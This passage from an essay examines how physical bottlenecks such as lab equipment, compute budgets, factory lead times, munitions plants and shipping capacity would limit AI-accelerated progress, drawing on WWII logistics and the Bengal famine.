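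Automated laboratories are an early attempt at this. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski and colleagues described the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and X-rayed the products. Software interpreted the X-ray patterns and chose what to try next. As first published, the paper reported that the A-Lab had tested 355 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day, and had made 41 of its 58 target compounds.

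Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the A-Lab's results and concluded that none of the materials was new. They thought the software had misidentified most of the products, and that chemists already knew the others. This weakens the claim of discovery much more than the claim of speed. The robots did work through hundreds of recipes, but the A-Lab couldn't interpret the results reliably at that pace.

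Interpreting an X-ray pattern is mostly thinking, so better AI could help a laboratory like this considerably. It could also choose better recipes, since only 37% of those the A-Lab tried produced their target. But each sample would still spend hours in a furnace, so testing ten times as many a day would require more furnaces as well as better AI.

Epoch AI found that 17% of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged using a general-purpose large language model, nearly as many as acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold. This figure measures how common AI use is, but it is little evidence of how much sooner researchers finish their work.

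### Why a million researchers cannot all start at once

Buying more furnaces or chips lets researchers run more experiments at the same time, but it doesn't help when they need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that economic models of AI research have overlooked this problem.

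He starts by noting that a second identical factory doubles the output of filters, while a second team that invents the same filter adds no new invention. Extra researchers therefore help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, let people do them at the same time and combine the results.

The usual models allow for some waste when research teams grow, but they still imply that enough researchers could make progress as fast as we like. Trammell thinks this is implausible. Adding any number of today's engineers to a robot factory's design team could not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

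In his model, useful research effort equals the smaller of the research input available and the amount that current methods can coordinate. He calls these methods "parallelization technology". Examples include an accurate simulator of the robot factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that lets many AI agents share a project.

What happens after AI automates research then depends on how fast these methods improve:

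- If they improve at least as fast as research input grows, the usual predictions of an explosion are unaffected.
- If they improve more slowly than research input but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If they only keep up well enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

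In this account, two things delay AI research. Some calculations in every training run need the results of earlier ones, so adding chips can shorten the run only up to a point. AI workers also have to avoid duplicating one another's work and learn from one another's results. That should be easier for them than for people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and read the same experiment logs. But if the copies share the same biases, a hundred of them may contribute less than two researchers who disagree.

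Waiting for a training run to finish can delay research for months. Epoch AI found that the time companies spend training their leading models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. A company that needed the result of a nine-month run before choosing its next step could take little more than one such step a year. In practice, it would learn most things from smaller models, so it would usually wait less time than its largest runs take.

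Trammell does not claim that an explosion will be slow, since hardly anyone has measured how quickly coordination improves. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and observing when additional agents start to duplicate work. Without such results, his argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts that simply multiply the number of AI researchers, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. He also thinks that a shortage of research input has usually limited progress more than coordination has, so past growth rates may contain little evidence about the coordination limit.

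The arsenic filter has the same problem in a simpler form. With enough pumps, technicians could test a thousand membranes in the year they now spend testing ten. That would help a lot if one of them worked. But if they all failed for a reason that only became visible after eleven months, testing the next batch would take another year.

### Who pays for the equipment

Many of these shortages come from budgets rather than a lack of machines to buy. Much university equipment depends on public grants and on what the institution already owns. In the 2022 survey, Gelles and colleagues found that 82% of academic AI researchers used computers on their own premises, compared with 52% in industry. Academics were also more likely to report that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it. Proposals for a US National AI Research Resource would have put $2.25 billion towards closing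 such gaps. Gelles and colleagues warned that subsidising compute alone could worsen inequality between researchers if some still lacked data and skilled staff.

Public budgets can also change faster than laboratories can plan. For fiscal year 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation by more than half and the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, by about 40%. Congress kept both budgets close to their previous levels, but the two agencies still cancelled thousands of existing grants during 2025. An AI system could suggest better experiments to a laboratory that lost its grant, but the laboratory would still need money for the reagents to run them.

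AI companies have plenty of money by comparison. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further compute growth at the leading companies.

These companies still have to divide their chips between researchers and customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At most 27% of that went to serving customers, down from 44% a year earlier, and at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

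Anthropic did this while turning business away. It told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. Its researchers and customers therefore compete for a limited supply of chips, and the company doesn't disclose how it allocates them. Giving researchers more chips means giving up sales that would help pay for future chips.

A company with enough money can sometimes get round the limit by renting from a rival. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. But renting only moves existing chips from one user to another. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that the industry was still not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record spending. Anthropic has to commit money to new capacity 12 to 18 months in advance.

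## Why factories take years to expand

Companies in many other industries wait even longer for new capacity than Anthropic does for computing power. Much of that time goes into putting up buildings, making machines and getting them to run properly. Better thinking can only partly speed up this work.

### From decision to full output

Suppose the company that makes the arsenic filter wants a new factory with ten coating lines. It has to go through roughly these stages:

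1. The directors decide to build, usually once they have firm orders and a lender.
2. The company finds a site with enough power and water, and obtains permits.
3. Contractors put up the building.
4. A machine-maker builds the coating lines to order and installs them.
5. The company hires and trains operators and repair staff.
6. The operators make trial batches, fix faults and check that the membranes meet the specification.
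7. Output climbs to the planned rate as staff learn to run the lines faster and raise the yield, which is the share of products good enough to sell.

Several of these stages can overlap. The company can order the coating lines while it waits for permits, and train operators at an old factory while contractors build the new one. But it can't install machines until the floor is built, or find out why batches fail until it has made some.

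Suppose permits take 6 months, the building takes 12, and the coating lines arrive 18 months after they are ordered. Installation takes another 3 months, trial batches take 6, and output takes a further year to reach the planned rate. Done one after another, these steps would take 57 months. If the company ordered the coating lines on the first day, they would arrive just as contractors finished the building, and the total would fall to 39 months. But the company would have to order all ten lines before it had a permit, and the permit might be refused.

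Under the faster plan, an AI system that obtained every permit in a day would save no time, since the machines would still take 18 months. It could help more in the last two stages, which might take months less if it worked out the cause of each defect immediately. Operators would still have to run material through the lines for the defects to show up.

### Running, converting or building

Building a new factory is usually the slowest way to increase output. The fastest is to run existing machines for longer, with night and weekend shifts, which may take only weeks if there are enough trained people and materials. Converting a plant that makes something else takes roughly a few months to two years, depending on how similar the products are. A large new plant typically takes one and a half to five years.

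Extra shifts often add less output than one would expect. *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, calculates how long American factories would need to replace the military's whole stock of each major weapon. It compares the normal production rate, based on one eight-hour shift five days a week, with the maximum rate that existing buildings and tools allow.

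The Apache helicopter is one example. Its factory could make 98 a year at the normal rate and 144 at the maximum, fewer than the nearly 300 you would expect from running three shifts instead of one. Replacing all 639 Apaches would take 6.5 years at the normal rate, or 4.8 years if the factory took a year to speed up and then ran at its maximum.

Across 38 major programmes, the average replacement time fell from 13.8 years to 8.4. Tripling output would have cut it to less than 5 years, but many factories lacked the space or tooling. The calculation assumes money is no obstacle, so it measures a physical limit. The true limit may be tighter, because some of the offices that supplied the data seem to have tripled the normal rate without checking whether the factory could produce that much.

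In 1999, the average replacement time at the maximum production rate was 6.6 years. The data don't show why it later rose, but Cancian and colleagues suspect that defence companies merged and got rid of spare capacity to cut costs. If so, financial decisions in the 2000s helped create the physical limit on production in 2020.

Converting factories to make new products can be slow even when the designs are finished. During the First World War, Britain and France gave the United States plans, working models and complete manufacturing processes for their weapons. Cancian and colleagues found that American companies still typically needed 12 to 18 months after a first order for artillery to produce it in quantity, because most of them lacked suitable equipment. This is fairly direct evidence that a sudden supply of good designs doesn't quickly raise production if factories stay the same.

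Modern weapons take longer. CSIS's 2026 assessment *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?* puts the manufacturing lead time for key munitions at 25 to 51 months. The Pentagon has agreed with manufacturers to raise capacity for Patriot interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles, from about 600 a year to 2,000, but only by 2030.

### Time in the queue and time in the workshop

A lead time includes the time the supplier takes to make the machine and any time the order spends waiting behind other customers' orders. A buyer with enough money can shorten its own wait by outbidding a customer further ahead, but that customer then waits longer, and no more machines get made. To shorten the wait for everyone, the supplier has to expand its own factory, which means going through the same seven stages.

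Many developers want large gas turbines to power data centres, but they face long waits, mostly because of the backlog of orders. At the start of 2026, GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of these turbines, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts. It planned to raise output to about 20 gigawatts a year, so a new customer faced a wait of around four years. Building a turbine takes much less time. The manufacturers could have expanded sooner, but they were cautious because earlier booms in orders had ended in collapse. They also depend on a small number of specialist foundries for the blades.

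The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that the average wait for a transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity, rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024. In mid-2025 it put the wait at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid. Transformers changed little over those years, so most of the increase probably came from orders queueing. The rest of the wait is harder to remove because manufacturers build each large transformer to order, skilled workers wind much of the coil by hand, and few mills make the special steel for the core.

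A leading-edge chip plant takes years to build, even if every supplier puts the buyer first. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, broke ground on its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and began volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later. It has built similar plants in roughly two years in Taiwan, where experienced contractors and suppliers are close by. Engineers have to install and adjust hundreds of machines in cleanrooms. A silicon wafer takes about three months to go through the whole process, so engineers may wait that long to learn whether a change worked. Makers of memory chips face similar delays.

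These plants need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for the finest patterns, which use extreme-ultraviolet light. It delivered fewer than 50 of them in 2025, and customers usually wait 12 to 18 months for one. ASML buys the mirrors for these machines from a single company, Zeiss, which needs many months to polish and measure them to the required precision. A chipmaker could get its machine sooner by paying more, but ASML can't make many more machines until Zeiss can make more mirrors.

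### What money bought in artillery shells

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the push to make more 155 mm artillery shells became an unusually clear test of how fast governments can raise production by spending more. The shell is a steel tube full of explosive that armies have made for generations. The need was urgent, and the US government was willing to pay.

The US Army was making about 14,000 shells a month before the invasion and aimed for 100,000 by October 2025. It spent $4.5 billion on shell production between February 2022 and September 2025, Vandiver (2026) reported in *Stars and Stripes*. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) found that output had reached only 36,000 a month by March 2026.

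The Army's forecasts for 155mm shell production slipped repeatedly. In 2024, it expected to make 70,000 to 80,000 shells a month by the end of that year, according to Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*. In June 2025, Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* reported that the Army would miss its October goal by a few months. A few weeks later, Minadeo's *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025) reported that output had been stuck at 40,000 a month for nearly a year. An Army spokesman blamed supply chains and raw materials, among other things.

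The inspectors identified the steel bodies as the main bottleneck. One set of factories forges the metal parts, and another fills them with explosive and packs them. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the figures for each metal-parts plant:

| Plant | Planned parts a month | Parts a month in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mesquite, Texas (new) | 30,000 | 0 |
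| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

The plants were making about 10,000 more metal parts a month than the number of finished shells the Army was receiving. Some of the parts may have been waiting for the next step, but the filling plants were also behind schedule, so metal parts were probably not the only bottleneck in March.

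The Mesquite plant accounts for nearly half of the gap between the Army's goal and its output. The Army spent $469 million on the plant, which the contractor General Dynamics owns and runs. General Dynamics received the order in November 2022 and opened the plant only 18 months later, in May 2024. By March 2026, the plant had not produced any parts that met the specification.

The plant's failure stemmed from an attempt to save time. Altman (2026) reported in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* that General Dynamics adapted machines designed for an older shell, the M107, to make the slightly longer and heavier M795. The older machines were available immediately, and the Army expected adapting them to be faster than getting new ones. The process was unproven, but the Army accepted the risk. It issued a stop-work order in August 2025, and General Dynamics later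 agreed to replace the equipment, reportedly with $200 million of its own money.

Money got the building up quickly, but it could not ensure that the machines inside would work. Mesquite also partly contradicts the claim that intelligence matters little in manufacturing. A better engineer, or a good enough AI system, might have predicted that the old machines would fail, and the Army could then have ordered the right ones in 2022. Better planning might have saved less time at Scranton, where the difficulty was upgrading equipment in a working plant.

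The expansion was also unbalanced. The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. Its revised plan for metal parts relies on 71,000 a month from the three older plants, 20,000 from Mesquite and 9,000 from other suppliers, who may not be ready until December 2028. Even if they all deliver, the Army will be able to fill 40,000 more shells a month than it has metal parts for. In November 2026, auditors warned that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to requirements (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

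Europe came closer to its target. An Estonian government paper estimated in early 2023 that European companies were making 20,000 to 25,000 shells a month, or at most 300,000 a year. By January 2024, the European Commission put annual capacity at a million and wanted to double it by the end of 2025. It gave €500 million to 31 projects (EUbusiness, *EUR 500m for ammunition production to strengthen EU's defence capabilities*), covering gunpowder, explosives and testing as well as shells (European Commission, 2025). In February 2026, the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said output had passed two million a year (Interfax-Ukraine, *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine*, 2026).

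If the figures are right, Europe increased its output at least sixfold in three years, while the United States increased its output about two and a half times in four years. The comparison is uncertain because the European figure comes from the official responsible for the programme, while inspectors checked the US figure. Statements about ammunition also often confuse factories' capacity with their actual output. One possible reason for Europe's faster growth is that it divided the expansion among many plants, while the US Army relied on a single unproven plant for 30% of its goal.

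European factories also had to wait for orders. In December 2024, Kubilius complained that governments weren't ordering enough and that manufacturers wouldn't expand without long-term contracts (Kyiv Independent, *EU to produce 2 million artillery shells in 2025*). Limited funding therefore caused part of the shortage, even during a war.

### Learning by making

Output from a new plant keeps improving after it opens because the people running it learn. In 1936, the engineer Theodore Wright showed that the cost of an aircraft fell by a roughly constant fraction each time the total number built so far doubled. Economists call this a learning curve and write it as

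C(n) = C(1)·n^(−b)

where C(n) is the cost of the nth unit and b sets how fast cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by a fraction 1−2^(−b). If b is 0.32, that fraction is about 20%, which is close to the long-run figure for solar panels.

Suppose the millionth arsenic filter costs $10 to make, and the cost falls by 20% each time the total number made doubles. The two-millionth then costs $8, the four-millionth $6.40 and the billionth about $1.08. A factory that made a million filters a year would take a thousand years to reach the billionth, while one that started at a million a year and doubled its output every year would take ten years.

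Learning also raises output directly. If the yield rises from 50% to 75%, the same coating lines produce 50% more saleable filters. But some learning is specific to one product, so a new design can set a factory back. If an AI system improved the filter every month, the operators might always be struggling with unfamiliar machines.

You can't tell from a learning curve how much of the fall in cost comes from practice and how much from research, larger plants or cheaper materials, because these usually happen together. AI could cut costs before the factory had made many filters if most of the gain comes from research, but not if it comes mainly from fixing faults that appear only when the line is running.

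### Plants built in months

Some factories are built very fast. Tesla told shareholders in 2019 that it had finished its Shanghai car factory 168 working days after getting permits, or about eight months. It broke ground in January 2019 and handed the first cars to employees at the end of December.

Unusually favourable conditions made this possible. Tesla had half a year to prepare after signing its agreement with the city in July 2018. The authorities approved permits quickly and helped arrange the power supply, Chinese banks lent money, and Shanghai already had experienced builders and suppliers of car parts. Tesla could also use what it had learned from making the same car in California since 2017, where it had reached its target of 5,000 a week six months late, after long trouble with its automated lines.

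Rheinmetall, a German arms manufacturer, says it built its new shell factory at Unterlüß, Germany, in 15 months. The Czech article *Rheinmetall otevřel největší muniční továrnu Evropy* (volny.centrum.cz) reports that more than 18 months passed between the first digging in February 2024 and the opening in August 2025. That is still quick for Europe, where large industrial projects usually take at least two years. But full output comes much later than the opening, as it did at Ford's wartime bomber plant at Willow Run. Rheinmetall plans to make 140,000 shells at Unterlüß in 2026 and to reach its full rate of 350,000 a year in 2027, according to UNN's *The new Rheinmetall plant has already delivered tens of thousands*.

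Rheinmetall has been much slower elsewhere. It signed contracts for a Lithuanian plant in November 2024 and expects production to begin in mid-2027. In Ukraine, it originally planned to start production by summer 2026, but it received land only in September 2025 and then met organisational and regulatory obstacles. GAU's *Rheinmetall’s planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown* (2026) reported in November that the project might close without making a shell. The company knew how to make shells in all three countries, so a lack of technical knowledge can't explain most of the difference.

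AI could give more companies one of Tesla's advantages by passing the lessons of one factory to the next almost instantly. Fast permits would depend on governments. Finding enough builders and machine-makers would be a harder problem if many industries tried to expand at once, unless robots could do much of the work. Tesla needed only one factory, in a city where other companies had already built the supply chain.

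## Shipping capacity and who gets it

Factories need ore, fuel and parts, and their products have to reach buyers. Most goods traded between countries go by sea, so a shortage of ships can hold back production even where there are enough factories.

### Tonnes, distance and days in port

Shipowners measure a fleet in deadweight tonnes, the total weight that its ships can carry, including fuel and stores. The cargo it can move in a year also depends on how often each ship completes a trip. For one ship,

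cargo per year = load × 365 / (days at sea + days in port)

where the days are those of one round trip. Suppose a ship carries 50,000 tonnes of ore, sails for 30 days each way and spends 10 days in port per round trip.

| Case | Days per round trip | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70 | 261,000 |
| Route 30% longer | 88 | 207,000 |
| Port time doubled | 80 | 228,000 |
| Both | 98 | 186,000 |

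On the longer route, 100 such ships can carry only as much as 80 could on the shorter one. Better planning can add some capacity, but even if AI eliminated all ten days in port, each ship would carry only 17% more, because it would still spend 60 days at sea. Ships can also sail faster, but that burns much more fuel.

Ships are specialised too, so an idle oil tanker can't be used to deliver robots. Tankers carry liquids, bulk carriers carry loose cargo such as ore and grain, and container ships carry goods packed in standard steel boxes.

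The Red Sea crisis shows how longer routes increase the need for ships. Since late 2023, attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement have led most container ships between Asia and Europe to avoid the Suez Canal and sail round Africa. The Houthis sank only a few ships, but the detour made voyages about 30% longer and raised the world's need for container shipping by about 11%, according to the *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. In 2024, the weight of cargo shipped by sea rose by 2.2%, while weight multiplied by distance travelled rose by 5.9%.

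### How the Allies divided their ships

In the Second World War, Britain and the United States had to decide which of their plans would go without ships. Leighton's *U.S. Merchant Shipping and the British Import Crisis* is the most detailed account of the worst months. He and Robert Coakley also wrote the US Army's official history of wartime logistics.

Before the war, Britain imported more than 50 million tons of dry cargo a year. It imported 31 million tons in 1941 and 23 million in 1942. It lost nearly 6 million deadweight tons of ships that year, and the surviving ships often took longer routes to avoid submarines. British factories and households were using up their stocks, while the armies in North Africa needed more ships than planners had expected.

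The two governments had agreed to treat their merchant fleets as a common pool. In practice, each kept control of its own ships, and two Combined Shipping Adjustment Boards, in London and Washington, arranged loans and exchanges between the fleets. A separate body, the Combined Chiefs of Staff, handled military planning.

This division of responsibility led to a serious misunderstanding. In November 1942, President Roosevelt promised Britain enough American ships to help raise its imports to 27 million tons in 1943, apparently without consulting his military chiefs. At the Casablanca conference in January, General Somervell, who ran the US Army's supplies, assumed the promise would require American ships to carry about 2.4 million tons, while the British were counting on more than 7 million. Somervell also expected Britain to lend ships back to the Americans. The total gap was more than a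 quarter of all the cargo the US Army shipped to its forces overseas that year, and neither side noticed it for almost seven weeks.

By March 1943, submarines were sinking more than four ships a day. American staff officers calculated that meeting every British request for shipping would cut the number of troops the US could send overseas that year from over 1.5 million to about 800,000. If the Americans refused and Britain still protected its imports, Britain would have to stop its share of the Arctic convoys to the Soviet Union and suspend supplies to its own forces in North Africa and the Indian Ocean until July.

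Somervell proposed cutting British imports instead. Lewis Douglas, deputy head of the civilian agency that controlled American merchant ships, told Roosevelt that the military always overstated its needs and that both programmes could go ahead if officials budgeted carefully. Before Douglas had finished speaking, Roosevelt agreed to keep his promise to Britain.

British imports rose from 4.5 million tons in the first quarter to 7.2 million in the second, and American operations did not collapse, though the generals had predicted they would. This was largely luck, because the Allies began to defeat the submarines in April. But Douglas was also right about the military's figures. Army ships often sailed without full loads, and the Army sometimes returned ships because it had no cargo ready. By August, the shortages that planners had forecast had disappeared.

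The Allies also put off an offensive in Burma and suspended the Arctic convoys for most of 1943, mainly because they needed the escort ships elsewhere. C. B. A. Behrens's volume on merchant shipping in Britain's official *History of the Second World War* has one chapter on shipping as a "stranglehold" on offensives and another on how it limited essential civilian services.

The shortage of ships was a physical limit, but the Allies made it worse by allocating ships to cargo that didn't exist. Accurate figures from the Army would have freed some of those ships immediately. AI could be very useful in this kind of planning, although it would have to rely on figures from people who have reasons to exaggerate.

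### What made the Liberty ships so quick to build

The Allies also overcame the shortage by building more ships. American yards completed 19.2 million deadweight tons of merchant ships in 1943, more than Britain's remaining dry-cargo fleet. Steel shortages had kept Roosevelt from ordering the yards to work at full capacity until October 1942.

Much of this tonnage consisted of Liberty ships, simple cargo ships built to a standard design. Sixteen yards delivered 2,699 of them in four years (Thompson 1999, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*). Workers assembled large sections elsewhere in the yard, then moved them to the slipway, the sloping berth where a ship is put together. The first Liberty ship took 244 days from keel laying to delivery. In 1943, a typical one took about 85 days, and the yards delivered an average of 3.4 a day (Naval Gazing, *Liberty Ships Part 3*).

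Economists often use these ships as an example of a learning curve driven by practice. Thompson checked the yards' wartime records and found that several assumptions behind this explanation were wrong. At Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles, output per worker rose as equipment per worker increased. It also rose as quality fell. Thompson measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew.

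The version Thompson published in 2001 is more cautious. It concludes that accounting for investment considerably changes the estimates of learning, and that part of the gain came from lowering quality. Practice still mattered, but much less than in the simple account.

In a similar programme, AI could replace some of the practice but not the cranes and workshops. Better design could have helped with the fractures, since small design changes largely fixed them.

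### Grain for Bengal

In January 1943, British Prime Minister Winston Churchill moved 52 of the 92 monthly sailings that normally served the Indian Ocean to the Atlantic. British officials expected this to bring Britain about 1.7 million more tons of imports that year. But the ships had also carried food and other necessities for civilians around the Indian Ocean. Leighton concludes that taking them away contributed to the famine that broke out later that year in Bengal, in British-ruled India, which by a common estimate killed three million people.

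That July, officials in India asked London for 80,000 tons of wheat a month for the rest of the year, enough to give about five million people half a kilogram a day each. On 4 August, Churchill declined to send it and kept wheat and ships for a stockpile to feed the Balkans after their liberation, according to History News Network's *Was Churchill Responsible for the Bengal Famine?*, which presents the journalist Madhusree Mukerjee's case.

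This was an allocation decision, since Britain still had ships and was using them for other things. The requested shipments would have totaled 400,000 tons over five months, about 1.5% of the 27 million tons Britain planned to import in 1943. They would have taken more than 1.5% of its shipping capacity if the voyage to Bengal was longer than the Atlantic crossing.

Defenders of the War Cabinet argue that it had no ships to spare. History Reclaimed, a British history website, points out that the Japanese had sunk nearly 900,000 tons of shipping in the Bay of Bengal by May 1943, and that preparations for the D-Day landings needed every available ship by February 1944. In *Stop Blaming Churchill*, the blogger james1940 says the official shipping histories show why more relief was impossible.

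Leighton, who co-wrote one of those histories, gives reasons to doubt this for August 1943. New ships had exceeded losses by more than 1.5 million tons a month in May and June, and the forecast deficits had disappeared. In July, military planners still suspected that the lull in sinkings was temporary, so the War Cabinet may have believed that ships were scarcer than they were. D-Day is a better explanation for the refusals of 1944.

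The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in Bengal starved because they could no longer afford food, not because the total supply had fallen, according to a post on the University of Oxford politics blog. If he was right, a bad harvest and missing imports explain less of the famine than many people assume. But extra wheat could still have lowered prices or gone directly to the hungry. The Open University notes that the War Cabinet discussed sending food to bring prices down.

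Some of the delay also occurred within India, where the provincial government was slow to act. History Reclaimed claims that the famine came under control quickly once the viceroy, Britain's chief representative in India, intervened. This suggests better distribution could have saved many lives even without more ships. A review of Mukerjee's book in The New York Review of Books accepts that fewer people would probably have died if Churchill had approved the wheat, but doubts that his refusal amounted to a "secret war". That seems a fair reading, though it doesn't tell us how many people the wheat would have saved.

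Historians also disagree about Churchill's motives. According to History Ireland's *Demographic crisis*, Leopold Amery, the minister responsible for India, wrote in his diary that Churchill might be right to consider hungry Bengalis less important than "sturdy Greeks" from "the war point of view". *Churchill and the Bengal famine* (2020), on Martin Plaut's blog, finds little evidence that Churchill's opinions of Indians influenced the War Cabinet's policies. Even if his opinions had no influence, ranking people by their usefulness to the war put Bengalis near the bottom.

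### The fleet today

The world's merchant fleet had a capacity of 2.5 billion deadweight tonnes at the start of 2026, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). That was 85 million more than a year earlier. Oil tankers and bulk carriers made up 69% of the total.

There is little sign of a general shortage of ships. Between 2010 and 2024, fleet capacity grew by 85%, while demand, measured as cargo multiplied by distance, grew by 53%. UNCTAD has warned that there may be too many ships, especially container ships, once they stop detouring around the Red Sea. But congested ports and closed routes can still disrupt deliveries.

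Ports were the main problem in 2021. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans spent less on services and more on goods, and container shipments from East Asia to North America grew by 19% in a year. Shipments in the other direction fell by 13%, leaving many empty containers in North America when they were needed in Asia. By January 2022, about a hundred container ships were waiting to unload at Los Angeles and Long Beach. Shipping companies used their record profits to order new ships, but many arrived only in 2024, after the shortage had ended.

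The closure of the Strait of Hormuz is a different problem, because ports inside the Persian Gulf have no other route to the ocean. War between the United States and Iran began on 28 February 2026. In late November, only 4 to 28 ships a day passed through the strait, depending on the count, compared with 85 to 140 before the war, according to The National's *Shipping review shows further pain ahead as disruption fuels cost of living* (2026). Extra tankers cannot solve the problem. Pipelines and overland routes can carry some of the cargo, but far from all of it.

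UNCTAD expects world seaborne trade to stay at its 2025 level of 12.3 billion tonnes in 2026, but expects longer voyages to raise demand for shipping by 1.5% (PortNews, *Global seaborne trade growth to grind to a halt in 2026*, 2026). The same article reports that the spot price of shipping a container more than doubled between January and August.

Today, ships go to whoever pays the most, and no international board divides them between countries. Poorer buyers therefore tend to lose out when ships are scarce. UNCTAD estimates that if marine fuel cost 70–80% more than in early 2026 for a sustained period, consumer prices would rise by 0.19% worldwide and by 0.35% in the least developed countries. These average increases are modest, but prices would probably rise much more for bulky goods such as grain.

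### How fast shipyards can expand

China, South Korea and Japan built 91% of the ship tonnage completed in 2025. Chinese yards delivered 58 million deadweight tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, 51% more than in the same months of 2025 and 64% of world output, according to ABC Color's *China acapara el 81,8 % de los nuevos pedidos mundiales de buques* (2026). At that rate, the world would build about 120 million deadweight tonnes in a year, and China's share would be about four times what American yards built in 1943. The United States built only five oceangoing commercial ships in 2022, according to Noahpinion's *Why can't the US build ships?*.

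Chinese yards have contracts to deliver 92.7 million deadweight tonnes of bulk carriers and tankers in 2028, three times as much as in 2025, according to PortNews' *Global shipbuilding orderbook hits record 172.3m CGT as China faces delivery risks* (2026). One of them, Hengli, delivered 4 ships in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 66 in the first ten months of 2026.

Some of these promises look doubtful. Yards that delivered no ships of the main commercial types between 2019 and 2023 now have 909 on order. Some companies sold places in their building schedules before the dry docks existed, according to PortNews' *Chinese yards hold all 152 orders for 5,000–7,499 TEU container ships* (2026). Engines are also in short supply, and the lender Danish Ship Finance expects many deliveries in 2027 and 2028 to be late.

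Even so, the growth at Chinese yards is strong evidence that heavy industry can expand quickly when customers sign contracts. Part of that growth came from reopening idle yards, which China can do only once. Niels Rasmussen of the shipping association BIMCO also warns in MarineLink's *Global Shipyard Orderbook Up 13%, China Dominates* (2026) that yards risk having too little work later. Gas-turbine makers held back from expanding for the same reason.

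### Light robots and heavy ore

Suppose AI-run factories made 100 million robots in a year, each weighing 70 kg. Together they would weigh 7 million tonnes, which is about 0.06% of the cargo that ships carried in 2025, or about five hours' worth.

Robots are bulky, so their weight understates the shipping capacity they would need. If 50 fitted in a 40-foot container, 100 million robots would fill two million containers. That is about a sixth of the container traffic from East Asia to North America in 2024, so sending them all on that route could cause delays. The materials to make them would also need transport, but even if each robot required ten times its weight in imported materials, the total would be only about 0.6% of world seaborne cargo.

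Doubling the world's trade in ore and fuel would be far harder. The bulk carriers and tankers that carry most of it have a total capacity of about 1.7 billion deadweight tonnes. The world's shipyards would need about 14 years to build a second fleet of that size at their 2026 rate, even if they built nothing else and replaced no old ships. Even after doubling their output, they would need about seven years. They might finish somewhat sooner by switching from container ships and gas carriers to bulk carriers, which take less work per tonne.

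The calculation also assumes that ships keep travelling as far as they do now. If buyers got their ore from mines half as far away, each ship could make nearly twice as many trips, though closer mines may not exist or may cost more to operate.

Shipping would therefore do little to slow discoveries, software or new medicines. Computer chips are valuable and light enough to go by air. A hundred million arsenic filters weighing a kilogram each would weigh 100,000 tonnes in total, about as much cargo as the world's ships carry every four minutes. But shipping could seriously delay an enormous expansion of steelmaking, construction or fuel use. An industry that doubled its use of imported ore every year would need twice as many ships after one year and four times as many after two.

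Local production could avoid some of this shipping. Making a tonne of steel takes roughly one and a half tonnes of iron ore, plus coal in most steelworks, so making it beside the mine would leave less to ship. Solar panels could save even more, because a single delivery can replace decades of imported fuel. But each region would need its own steelworks or power equipment, which take time to build, and smaller plants might cost more per tonne. Countries with little iron ore, such as Japan, would still have to import ore or steel.

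## How governments redirected production in the Second World War

New steelworks and ships take years to build, but a country can sometimes switch its industry to different products much faster. The largest test was the Second World War, when the United States raised defence spending from about 2% of GDP in 1940 to about 38% in 1944.

The defence figures below come from the federal budget's historical tables, which use years ending in June. The aircraft figures are rounded and leave out civilian planes. The last column compares the government's factories and machines with those of private manufacturers, using estimates from the economic historian Alexander Field's *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025).

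| Year | Defence spending (% of GDP) | Military aircraft built | Government-owned capital (% of private manufacturing capital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2 | 6,000 | – |
| 1941 | 6 | 19,000 | 8 |
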